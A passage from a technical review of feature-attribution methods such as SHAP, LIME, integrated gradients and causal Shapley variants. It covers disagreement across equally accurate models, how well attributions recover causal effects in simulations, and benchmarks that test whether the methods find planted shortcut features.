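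Laberge and colleagues object that an average still looks like a full ranking. In their experiment, averaging the five networks gave x₂ a score of 4.65 and x₁ a score of 3.90, which suggests a difference that isn't there. They prefer to keep only the statements on which all good models agree. Here that leaves x₁ and x₂ above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, with no order between x₁ and x₂. This is more cautious, but a single unusual model can remove a statement that all the others support.

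### Global importance and local scores

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem and the experiment with five networks both concern local scores. Caraker and colleagues' theorem, survey and flip rates concern global importance, which is usually the average size of a feature's SHAP scores over many cases.

The proof itself carries over, since it needs only two models that order the features differently, and the order can come from a single prediction. How often this happens is less clear. In a section on the difference, Caraker and colleagues argue that local scores are at least as unstable on average, because averaging over cases smooths out some of the variation between models:

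Var_f(E_x[|φⱼ|]) ≤ E_x[Var_f(|φⱼ|)],

where f varies over training runs and x over cases. The inequality holds if the cases are chosen independently of the training run. But the chance of a flip also depends on the gap between the two features' scores, and this can be much wider for one person than it is on average. An applicant with an ordinary income and enormous debts may get the same top reason from every model. The argument is therefore a warning about local scores in general, not a proof about each one.

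Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on 10,000 artificial loan applications in which five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, had correlations of 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the top reason for refusal differed between models.

### Is each score right about its own model?

One defence of the scores is that a model relying on salary should get a different explanation from one relying on bonus. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) call this principle model relativism in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They criticise benchmarks that compare every explanation with one fixed answer, because these reward a method for hiding real differences between models. Such differences can matter, for example, to a lender who wants to choose, among equally accurate models, one that doesn't use a protected trait.

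Caraker and colleagues largely agree. They write that an unstable ranking is not wrong about the model it came from but cannot be replicated, and that someone debugging a deployed model should look at that model's own scores. The defence succeeds for this purpose because the arbitrary step was training one model instead of another, and the attribution describes the model that resulted.

The defence is weaker against the savings example, which involves no retraining. The score of +0.2 is a correct Shapley value for each of the three models, but a user who reads it as "saving more would help" is wrong about two of them.

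It also offers little to someone who wants to learn about the world. If two models fit the data equally well but rank salary and bonus in opposite orders, the data have not established which matters more for repayment. An analyst who trained only one of the models would see a definite order and no sign that it was an accident of training. Laberge and colleagues likewise say that contradictory explanations are a problem when the goal is to understand the process that generated the data, and not just one model.

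Checking several models can expose this kind of accident. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) reports that using a set of good models instead of one can bring attributions closer to the known answer. But agreement between models is not evidence of causation. In the original loan example, every accurate model would give postcode the same score, so averaging their scores would not reveal that income is the cause. Equal scores for two features are just as ambiguous, because salary and bonus may tie even if salary affects repayment and bonus is merely correlated with it.

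## Simulations: do attributions recover true causal effects?

In a simulation, researchers know the true causes of the outcome because they write the causal equations. They choose a causal graph, generate data from it, train a model on the data, and compare the model's attributions with the true effects. For example, if risk = 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress + noise, one more unit of smoking adds 2 to the risk.

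Scores can disagree with the true effects because the model learned the wrong relationships, because the attribution method described the model inaccurately, or because the score measures something other than an effect. A simulation can prove that a method fails in some setting, but good agreement doesn't prove that the method is safe to use on real data, because nobody knows how closely a simulated graph resembles the one that produced a hospital's records.

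### How business researchers read the scores

Many researchers treat attributions as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* surveys 150 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the writers clearly drew conclusions about the data and not just about the model, and another 15% used ambiguous wording. Leading journals published about three quarters of the clear cases, roughly their share of the whole sample, so the practice is not confined to weaker journals.

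The papers typically claimed that a feature with positive scores raises the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that the top few features drive the outcome. In one of them, Berger recommended combining a machine-learning model with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard method of linear regression.

The researchers who did the survey then tested such claims on 5,000 simulated loan applications with ten features, where approval depended on a weighted sum. They used three measures:

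- Directionality is how often a feature's score has the same sign as its true effect.
- Concordance is the correlation between the ranking by score and the ranking by true effect.
- Relevance is the share of the k largest effects that appear among the k highest scores.

They call agreement on these measures "data-alignment". They compared the scores with marginal effects, the change in the outcome per unit change in a feature. They point out that marginal effects in real data are not always causal, but here the effects came from the equations that generated the data.

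The model was a neural network that predicted 86% of decisions correctly. Its SHAP scores did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance. LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures.

### Why SHAP's signs look wrong

SHAP's poor result follows largely from what it measures. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient, β, times the difference between its value and the feature's average. One simulated applicant had no missed payments, while the average was 12. Missed payments make approval less likely, so β is negative. The difference, 0 − 12, is also negative, so the score is positive. This is correct, because a clean record helped this applicant, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the positive score that missed payments help people get loans.

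If a feature's values are spread evenly around the average, its SHAP score has the opposite sign to its effect for half of all applicants, even when the model is perfect. The researchers derive this from the same formula and correct for it by dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Concordance then rose from about 0 to about 0.6.

Another test used 100 datasets with independent features and no noise in the outcome, which are almost ideal conditions. When there were more than 20 features, the uncorrected SHAP scores had the right sign less than half the time. LIME was right only about half the time. LIME's result is more worrying because its coefficients are supposed to approximate slopes, so their signs should not depend on whether a feature's value is above or below average.

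### What raised and lowered agreement

Both LIME and the corrected SHAP scores matched the true effects more closely when the network was more accurate. The three networks had accuracy scores of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even at 0.99, neither method matched the true effects completely.

Attributions matched the true effects less well when features were correlated. In the original data, the credit score depended partly on other features, such as missed payments, and LIME rarely or never identified the features with the largest effects. When the researchers made all the features independent, LIME was good at finding the top three. In the original data, being married also made an applicant more likely to have a cosigner, and both methods almost never gave "married" the right sign. However, the direct effect of being married was only a fiftieth as large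 as that of the credit score, so a model could get it wrong and still predict well.

Several changes to the procedure helped:

- LIME improved with a larger bandwidth and 10,000 altered copies instead of 1,000, and also when the researchers averaged 100 runs.
- Both methods improved on some measures when the network had 2 hidden units instead of 100, although it was almost as accurate.
- Averaging over ten networks helped LIME but not SHAP.

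Averaging SHAP and LIME scores together did not help.

The researchers also tried these changes on real home loan applications from a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. For ten of the twelve features, the corrected SHAP scores matched the sign of the coefficient in a published regression significantly more often than the uncorrected scores did. Those coefficients are themselves estimates from observational data and could reflect confounding.

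They advise using attributions to propose hypotheses about the data, never to confirm them. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that predict whether a restaurant will survive, then estimated the causal effects of those features with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

### When a change in the prediction equals a real effect

Changing a model's input does reveal a real effect under some conditions. If the model's output is exactly the average outcome for people with the given features, then setting feature j to xⱼ for everyone and averaging the output adjusts for all the other features as confounders. The result equals E[Y | do(Xⱼ = xⱼ)] if the other features account for every common cause of Xⱼ and Y and none of them is an effect of Xⱼ or Y. The lender's model with both income and postcode meets these conditions for postcode, and changing everyone's postcode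 to a northern one correctly leaves its average prediction unchanged.

Cheng and colleagues ask the simpler question of whether a feature has any direct effect at all. For a yes-or-no feature, they change its value from 0 to 1 with the other features fixed, and average the change in the prediction over all cases. They prove that this average is non-zero for direct causes of the outcome, and only for those, under four conditions:

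- The model reproduces the true probabilities exactly.
- The variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome, even indirectly.

The independence condition excludes cases like Y = X₁·X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are each −1 or +1. There, changing X₁ raises Y in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the average change is zero even though X₁ is a cause. Even when all four conditions hold, a zero only means there is no direct effect.

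Cheng and colleagues relax the condition about unobserved variables by also counting a feature as correct if it is a proxy for a hidden cause. By that standard, postcode counts as correct in the model that never receives income, because postcode is an observed effect of income, the hidden cause. This standard is reasonable for judging what information the model has picked up, but moving to a different postcode still would not help anyone repay.

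The simulations tested the theory on data from random causal graphs. With no hidden variables, the features that changed the prediction agreed almost completely with the direct causes. With two to six hidden variables that had observed stand-ins, average agreement was between 84% and 99%. With hidden causes that had no stand-in, it fell to between 69% and 86%. The measure seems to count only how many true causes the method found, so these figures may not show how often the method also flagged features that were not causes.

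Two equally accurate models can also differ in how well they reflect the causes. In simulated car insurance data, the direct causes of the cost were damage to the car, the car's value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six highest entries for the regression all concerned damage or theft, but the random forest ranked a severe accident fourth. An accident presumably affects the cost through the damage it does, and the random forest used the accident as a shortcut.

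### Building a causal graph into Shapley values

These conditions often fail, so researchers have developed methods that take the causal graph as an additional input. Causal Shapley values, proposed in 2020, define the output for a set S of kept features as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Marginal removal has a similar formula, but it changes only the values entered into the model. Here the intervention changes the real-world features, so any features they affect change too. The scores estimate how much each real-world feature contributes to the model's output, including through its effects on other features.

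Asymmetric Shapley values, also from 2020, use conditional removal but average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. An indirect cause then gets credit for its influence through other features.

The loan example shows how much both methods depend on the graph. Suppose the model receives income and postcode but uses only income. It predicts 0.9 for a northern applicant with a high income, and its average prediction is 0.765. If income causes postcode, moving everyone north does not change their incomes, so the average prediction stays at 0.765. If postcode causes income, moving everyone north raises the average to 0.84.

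| | Income causes postcode | Postcode causes income |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | Income +0.135, postcode 0 | Income +0.0975, postcode +0.0375 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Income +0.135, postcode 0 | Income +0.06, postcode +0.075 |

Since the data fit both graphs equally well, the analyst has to know which way the arrow points before calculating the scores.

### The breakfast example

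Even with the right graph, the methods can disagree about features that are not causes of the outcome. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the patient who eats before a blood test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 units with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a patient ate 100 units at breakfast and has a reading of 140. The expected reading after that breakfast is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the patient probably does not have diabetes. The probability of diabetes is 2% given both the breakfast and the reading, 61% given only the reading, and still 15% given only the breakfast.

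The ordinary Shapley value with conditional removal averages over the two possible orders. Breakfast changes nothing if it comes first, and lowers the probability from 61% to 2% if it comes second, so its score is about −0.30, which makes the large breakfast look protective.

Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, intervenes on the other features instead of observing them. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, it replaces the usual change in the expected outcome with

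E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Suppose a doctor sets the patient's glucose to 140 with an infusion. The reading then gives no information about diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate doesn't help interpret it. Breakfast therefore adds nothing in either order and scores 0. The score for glucose doesn't change because nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so setting breakfast gives the same result as observing it.

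Do-Shapley values, introduced in 2022, replace the model's output with the expected real-world outcome after an intervention, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. The published formulas for five kinds of Shapley value give this patient the following scores.

| | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, conditional removal | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Causal Shapley values | −0.35 | +0.23 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 | −0.13 |
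| cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.17 |
| Do-Shapley values | 0 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values still make breakfast look protective because they measure effects on the model's output, and the model subtracts the meal's expected effect from the glucose reading. The do-Shapley values for breakfast and the glucose reading are both zero because neither causes diabetes. Do-Shapley values are the right choice for finding causes of the outcome, but they would be useless for explaining a diagnosis.

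So cc-Shapley does not identify causes, because it credits glucose, an effect of the disease. It removes only the misleading associations created by observing a common effect. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. This patient's probability of diabetes is 13 percentage points below average, but the only non-zero score is +0.17. Martin and Haufe accept this as necessary to remove the credit from breakfast.

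In another simulation, ordinary Shapley values had the wrong sign for a real cause. A high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes and also raises glucose directly. When the model has a patient's glucose and average blood sugar, a high BMI partly explains those readings, which makes diabetes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values were therefore negative for patients with a high BMI, while cc-Shapley values were positive.

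These tests used known graphs. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems and used an algorithm to learn each graph. Adding a second feature that acted mainly as a collider often changed the first feature's ordinary coefficient greatly but left its causal version almost unchanged. The systems had the kind of noise that lets this algorithm recover the direction of the arrows, and real data may not have it.

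### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also learns the graph from data. Its first algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent once certain others are known. It then finds the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link.

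Like causal Shapley values, Causal SHAP uses the graph to replace missing features with values that fit those features' causes. It then uses the graph to estimate each feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome, multiplies the feature's score by that share, and rescales the scores so that they add up to the usual difference.

Ng and colleagues tested it on data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which is harmless. They compared its scores with ordinary SHAP scores for a model that received only the true causes.

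| | Model with true causes only | KernelSHAP | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 3.24 | 5.35 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Coffee | Not included | 1.95 | 0 |

Causal SHAP comes much closer to the reference scores. But KernelSHAP's score for coffee indicates that the model used it. Causal SHAP would have given coffee a score of 0 however heavily the model relied on it, because the learned graph has no path from coffee to cancer. The rescaling moved most of coffee's credit to smoking. Causal SHAP would therefore mislead an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the coffee data were wrong.

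In a second simulation, sleep affected heart disease only through BMI. Causal SHAP gave sleep a score of 2.24, compared with 0.32 from KernelSHAP and a reference score of 3.64, so it recovered much, but not all, of the indirect effect.

The results on real medical data are weak evidence that Causal SHAP identifies causes. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best alternative scored 0.8589, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Even a much higher score would show only that the top features predict the disease well. Causal SHAP also assumes no hidden variables, which is rarely safe in medicine.

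### What happens when the graph is wrong

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors in the graph affect the scores. The method extends integrated gradients by predicting each feature from its direct causes and giving those causes credit for the part they predict.

For example, suppose the model's output is simply x₂, and x₂ equals 3·x₁ plus an unrelated term. The reference is zero for both features, and the case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Ordinary integrated gradients give all 5 points to x₂, while the causal version gives 3 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The score of 3 is the true effect on the output of raising x₁ from 0 to 1, even though the model never uses x₁. But directly raising x₂ from 0 to 5 would raise the output by 5, so the score of 2 understates the effect of x₂. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours features at the start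 of causal chains and is unsuitable for debugging models.

The study compared the scores with the true effects of interventions on the model's output in simulated systems. For features with no causes of their own, the method's ranking matched the true one almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours instead of minutes, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Both causal methods were given the true equations, so they were tested under the best possible conditions.

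Michiels and colleagues then introduced errors into the graph. Removing or reversing arrows made the results worse, but adding false arrows did almost no harm, because the method estimates a false arrow's strength from data and can estimate it as close to zero. This suggests that an analyst who is unsure whether one feature affects another should include the arrow if its direction is clear. A hidden confounder distorted the sizes of the scores, and a more flexible model of the relationships between features would not fix this.

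### Explaining an effect instead of a prediction

Two methods from 2026 estimate effects on the outcome and need no model's prediction to explain. The Causal Attribution Score (CAS), by Georgiades and Varnava, starts with a list of possible actions and divides their combined effect among them. For a person with features x, the value of a set S of actions is

v(S) = E[Y(a(S)) | X = x],

the average outcome if that person received the actions in S and no others. CAS calculates Shapley values from these outcomes and converts their sizes into shares.

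For example, suppose training alone raises a person's income by 10, a bonus alone does nothing, and the two together raise it by 20. Looking at each action separately would give training all the credit. The Shapley values are 15 for training and 5 for the bonus, so CAS gives them 75% and 25% of the credit.

In simulations with three actions, CAS had an average error of 0.107 in these shares, compared with 0.173 for a method that considered each action separately. CAS identified the most important action 80% of the time, compared with 78% for the simpler method. When the actions did not interact, the two methods were equally accurate. In real use, CAS needs an experiment or data that include every important confounder, because the effects must be estimated before CAS can divide them.

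FADO, by Flaxman and colleagues, requires neither a graph nor a list of actions. Its network, trained on simulated systems, estimates

E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

for each feature, where +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the average. It reports the result in standard deviations of the outcome.

Flaxman and colleagues compared FADO with a baseline that treats each feature's correlation with the outcome as its effect. For linear systems, FADO's estimates correlated much more strongly with the true effects (0.95 against 0.62), but hidden confounders removed much of this advantage (0.74 against 0.60). FADO also made larger errors on features with no effect, averaging 0.17 instead of 0.02. The test systems came from the same families as the training systems, so the results could be worse on real data that doesn't resemble any of those families.

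### Is explanation a causal problem in disguise?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that the whole field of explainable AI is "causality in disguise". In Karimi's view, the causal model of the relevant system provides the correct answer with which to compare explanations. Researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of such an answer, and Karimi argues that they should put more effort into finding it. Karimi sorts explanations into those about the data, the model and individual decisions, and proves that the true causal model is sufficient for all three.

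The proof does not settle much, because Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model. But the argument helps separate questions about a model's output, where the causal model is the program itself, from questions about the outcome, where the causal model is usually unknown.

An obvious objection is that using a wrong graph replaces one error with another. In the loan example, reversing one arrow wrongly gives postcode credit. If Causal SHAP's algorithm missed a link, a real cause could instead score exactly zero. These wrong scores may also do more harm than ordinary attributions, because users have more reason to trust a method called "causal".

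However, someone who reads an ordinary SHAP score as an effect on the outcome, without a graph, still assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the feature is not an effect of the outcome. An explicit graph at least lets other people see and challenge these assumptions. For example, a doctor can object to an arrow from glucose to diabetes without knowing about Shapley values.

This makes graph-based scores preferable for questions about the outcome when there is good independent evidence for the graph, such as experiments or the order of events. When several graphs are plausible, Ng and colleagues suggest combining them in future versions of their method, but a simple average could hide the disagreement between them. In the loan example, averaging the causal Shapley values from the two graphs would give postcode a score of about +0.02, which is wrong under both. Reporting the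 scores for each graph and identifying the arrow that makes them differ would be more useful.

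## Experiments on models whose relied-on features are known

When attribution scores don't match the true causes in a simulation, either the model or the attribution method may be wrong. Researchers can separate the two if they know in advance which inputs the model relies on. A faithful attribution should then highlight those inputs, whether or not they are related to the outcome. Researchers can get such a model in four main ways: keep it simple, plant a shortcut in its training data, set its weights by hand, or intervene on its internal parts. These experiments test only whether attributions identify causes of the model's prediction.

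### LIME's first tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models when they introduced it. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, with each model using at most ten words per review. They could read those words directly off the model. LIME then picked ten words for each review. On average, it found more than 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

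A greedy method, which repeatedly removed the most influential remaining word, did poorly on decision trees because changing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree's output. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect effects that appear only when several words change. But the 90% figure is the share of the words used by the model that LIME found, so it doesn't account for words that LIME listed wrongly. If a model used four words, LIME's list of ten could include all four along with six that the model ignored.

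Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users. In one test, they declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and LIME was better than the alternatives at showing which predictions depended on those words. In another, the simulated user chose between two classifiers. They added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped distinguish the classes. They looked for pairs of random forests with almost the same validation accuracy but test accuracies at least 5 percentage points apart.

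The simulated user read explanations for a few validation reviews, marked every artificial feature in them, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on marked features. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with the greedy method. LIME's results were best when a program chose reviews whose explanations covered many important features.

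However, the simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight. The test is good evidence that LIME lists the shortcuts a model uses, but a real user would still have to recognise them as shortcuts.

### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

Nobody can tell which features a large neural network relies on just by inspecting it, so researchers plant a feature that predicts the label and train the network on the altered data. But the network may ignore the planted feature. If every X-ray that shows cancer also has a watermark, a network could still rely on the tumour. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark where the background of a photo always indicated whether the animal was a dog or a bird. The benchmark treated the background as the only correct attribution, but a network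 trained on it could also classify the photos accurately from the animals alone.

Their solution is to spoil the original labels. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Without a planted feature, no model can then have an expected accuracy above

p* = max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the new labels are assigned at random, with equal odds, and p* is 50%. The researchers then alter each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model with an expected accuracy above p* must be using the watermark. A model that guessed would have practically no chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right.

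A missing watermark is also informative, since it identifies a negative image. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area where the watermark could appear as the correct answer, even in images without one. They measure the share of the attribution that falls in this area:

share = Σ_{i in area} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. When the new labels are coin flips and the model is nearly perfect, they expect a share close to 100%.

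### How much credit reaches the planted feature

They trained 100 image classifiers, each on two similar bird species and one of five alterations: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random noise, or a watermark. They analysed the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. The attribution methods were LIME, simple gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), GradCAM (which uses the activity of the network's filters), and GradientSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses gradients instead of KernelSHAP's masks).

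No method consistently gave close to 100% of the credit to the area associated with the label. GradientSHAP did best, giving an average of 69% to areas that covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the area received roughly three times as much credit as one outside it. This is clearly better than chance, but almost a third of the credit went to pixels that had no association with the label.

The methods often located a watermark better when it was present than when the model relied on its absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark by covering it but can't easily create one. Covering patches of an image without a watermark may therefore barely change the output, even though the model is relying on the watermark's absence.

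The shares also did not track how much the networks relied on the planted feature. A network must have relied on that feature more as it became more accurate during training, but only GradientSHAP's share for watermarks rose consistently.

Another test raised r, which made the birds themselves informative again. If r = 0.7 and the classifier is perfect, the planted feature alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it to the original image raises accuracy from at most 70% to 100%. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, at least 40 of the total 50 percentage points, so its share should be at least 80%. In general, the minimum share is 1.5 − r. The share GradientSHAP assigned to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its shares for the other alterations showed no such trend.

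GradientSHAP also assigned higher attributions to large watermarks than to small ones, although the networks depended on both. Users need more help finding the small ones, which they are less likely to notice on their own.

For some alterations, it is too strict to require 100% of the credit to fall inside the altered area. To tell whether someone has darkened the centre of a photo, a network might compare it with the edges. The edges would then be suppressor variables, like age in the blood pressure example, and giving them some credit could be correct. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without looking at the rest of the image.

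### Attention and rationales

Zhou and colleagues used the same approach to test two kinds of text model that seem to provide their own explanations. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Only the articles could then help a model predict the label.

The first kind of model combines the words of a review using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes. The network was more than 97% accurate, but articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of its attention. One possible reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies the weights, so the weight on a nearby noun can also carry information about the article. If so, the weights don't reliably show which words matter.

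In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the articles in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, and the uninformative articles received 12.6%.

Rationale models, which select some of the words and predict from those alone, did much better. Zhou and colleagues trained one type by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and another with a smooth approximation of the selection step. In the easier version, all but one of these models selected the articles nearly perfectly. The exception tended to select the first few words of each review, though its selections still included some articles.

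In the harder version, the rationales again consisted almost entirely of articles, but they often included uninformative ones and left out informative ones, especially in the models trained by reinforcement learning. Leaving some out is not a serious fault, because a single informative article determines the label. Including uninformative ones is more misleading, because a reader would assume they affected the prediction. Zhou and colleagues did not run LIME or SHAP on these reviews, so the experiment does not directly compare those methods with rationale models.

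### Signals that the user does not know about

A user who does not know about a watermark may look only at images without one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation by computer and in a user study. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photos of dog breeds. In each case they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

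The experiments covered four gradient-based attribution methods: simple gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. They did not include LIME or SHAP, so the results may not apply to either.

To check what a model relied on, they added the signal to images and watched the prediction. The spurious score for a signal that goes with class j is

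P(model predicts j after someone adds the signal | model predicted another class before).

They called a model spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They then compared attribution maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three main comparisons:

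- Known-signal detection compares a spurious model's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user looking at ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the maps of the two models for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the map looks much the same whether or not the model uses the signal.

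The table gives the results for bone age. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored about the same as simple gradients.

| | Tag, simple gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, simple gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

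The methods highlighted a known tag fairly well and stripes about as well, but they largely failed to highlight the blur, even in images that contained it.

The maps gave false alarms even for the tag, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from normal models with the ideal map for a spurious model. For dog photos and simple gradients, the similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for models that did rely on the tag.

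Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown signal. The numbers support this for guided backpropagation, because the two models' maps for ordinary images were very similar. The case is weaker for the other methods, because a similarity of 0.37 is weak on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. But two normal models might differ just as much, and someone inspecting a single model would have no second map to compare.

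### Information that people may not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise these measures for lacking a baseline. In their toy example, a perfect set of maps had a known-signal score of 1.000, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict from an explanation alone whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy, where 50% is chance. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30. Integrated gradients was the only attribution method they tested.

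The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes, depending on the signal, and 99% to 100% of the time for three-dimensional ones. It beat chance even for images that lacked the signal and came from a class that never had it, with accuracies of 59% to 69% for flat shapes and at least 98% for three-dimensional ones.

So attribution maps can contain information about an unknown shortcut, but a user may not be able to find it. Cardozo and colleagues say that the maps for such images show no obvious sign that a person could use. Their classifier also learned from 140 labeled networks, half of them trained on the signal it had to detect. Someone auditing one model for an unknown shortcut has no such labeled examples. The classifier may also have picked up side effects of training on altered images, which would not show what the model relied on for a particular prediction.

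### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested LIME and three families of gradient-based methods on text. They inserted made-up words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that the label depended on a single word, on a word that mattered only if a second word was also present, or on the order of two words. Real shortcuts can also depend on several words together. For example, some film-review classifiers rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself.

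Tests confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets where only the shortcut could predict the label, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than one percentage point. An attribution method did well if it gave the planted words the highest scores.

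Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even with simple shortcuts. A method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model. Small choices greatly affected the results, including whether to explain the model's probability or the raw output from which it is calculated.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, explains why that last choice can matter. Suppose either of two words is enough to make a model confident. Removing one might lower the log-odds, the model's raw output, from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability would fall only from 0.989 to 0.943. A score based on probability would therefore make the word look almost irrelevant.

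Delaunay applied LIME and KernelSHAP to language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. One set of tests used clinical notes in which code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt" changed the urgency of the case according to planted rules. Some rules required either of two words and others required both. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, using log-odds made scores for pairs of words more reliable for detecting the either-word rules but worse for detecting rules that required both words.

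Neither probabilities nor log-odds worked consistently better for ordinary text. In one task that asked whether one sentence followed from another, KernelSHAP's linear formula accounted for a median of 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities and 33% of the variation in its log-odds. Even accurately calculated word scores can therefore leave out most of how a model responds when words are missing.

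### Networks built by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that planting features in the data is not enough to establish which ones a network relies on, because it may learn only some of them. They trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edges. It was 100% accurate but used only the objects at the edges.

This is a good objection to tests that expect a method to highlight every planted feature. It applies less to Zhou and colleagues' image test, which only requires the attribution to fall somewhere inside the altered area.

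To avoid the problem altogether, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand. It has 17 layers, counts the pixels of several colours and reports which colour is most common. For a target colour (R, G, B), it calculates for each pixel (r, g, b)

C = max(0, [r = R] + [g = G] + [b = B] − 2),

where each square bracket equals 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't. C is therefore 1 when all three values match and 0 otherwise. Pixels of the target colour raise the probability of that answer, and pixels of the competing colours lower it, so the researchers know the correct sign of every score as well as its location.

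DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong, even giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. LIME's accuracy depended on the program that divided the image into patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, LIME scored below 0.5 with one program, between 0.5 and 0.6 with another, and above 0.6 with the Segment Anything Model, a large neural network for outlining objects. Integrated gradients scored below 0.5 with a black reference image and above 0.5 with one that matched the dark grey of the actual background.

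The right settings made a large difference, but the researchers could identify them only because they had designed the images. For an ordinary photo, nobody knows which patches or background colour would be right for the network.

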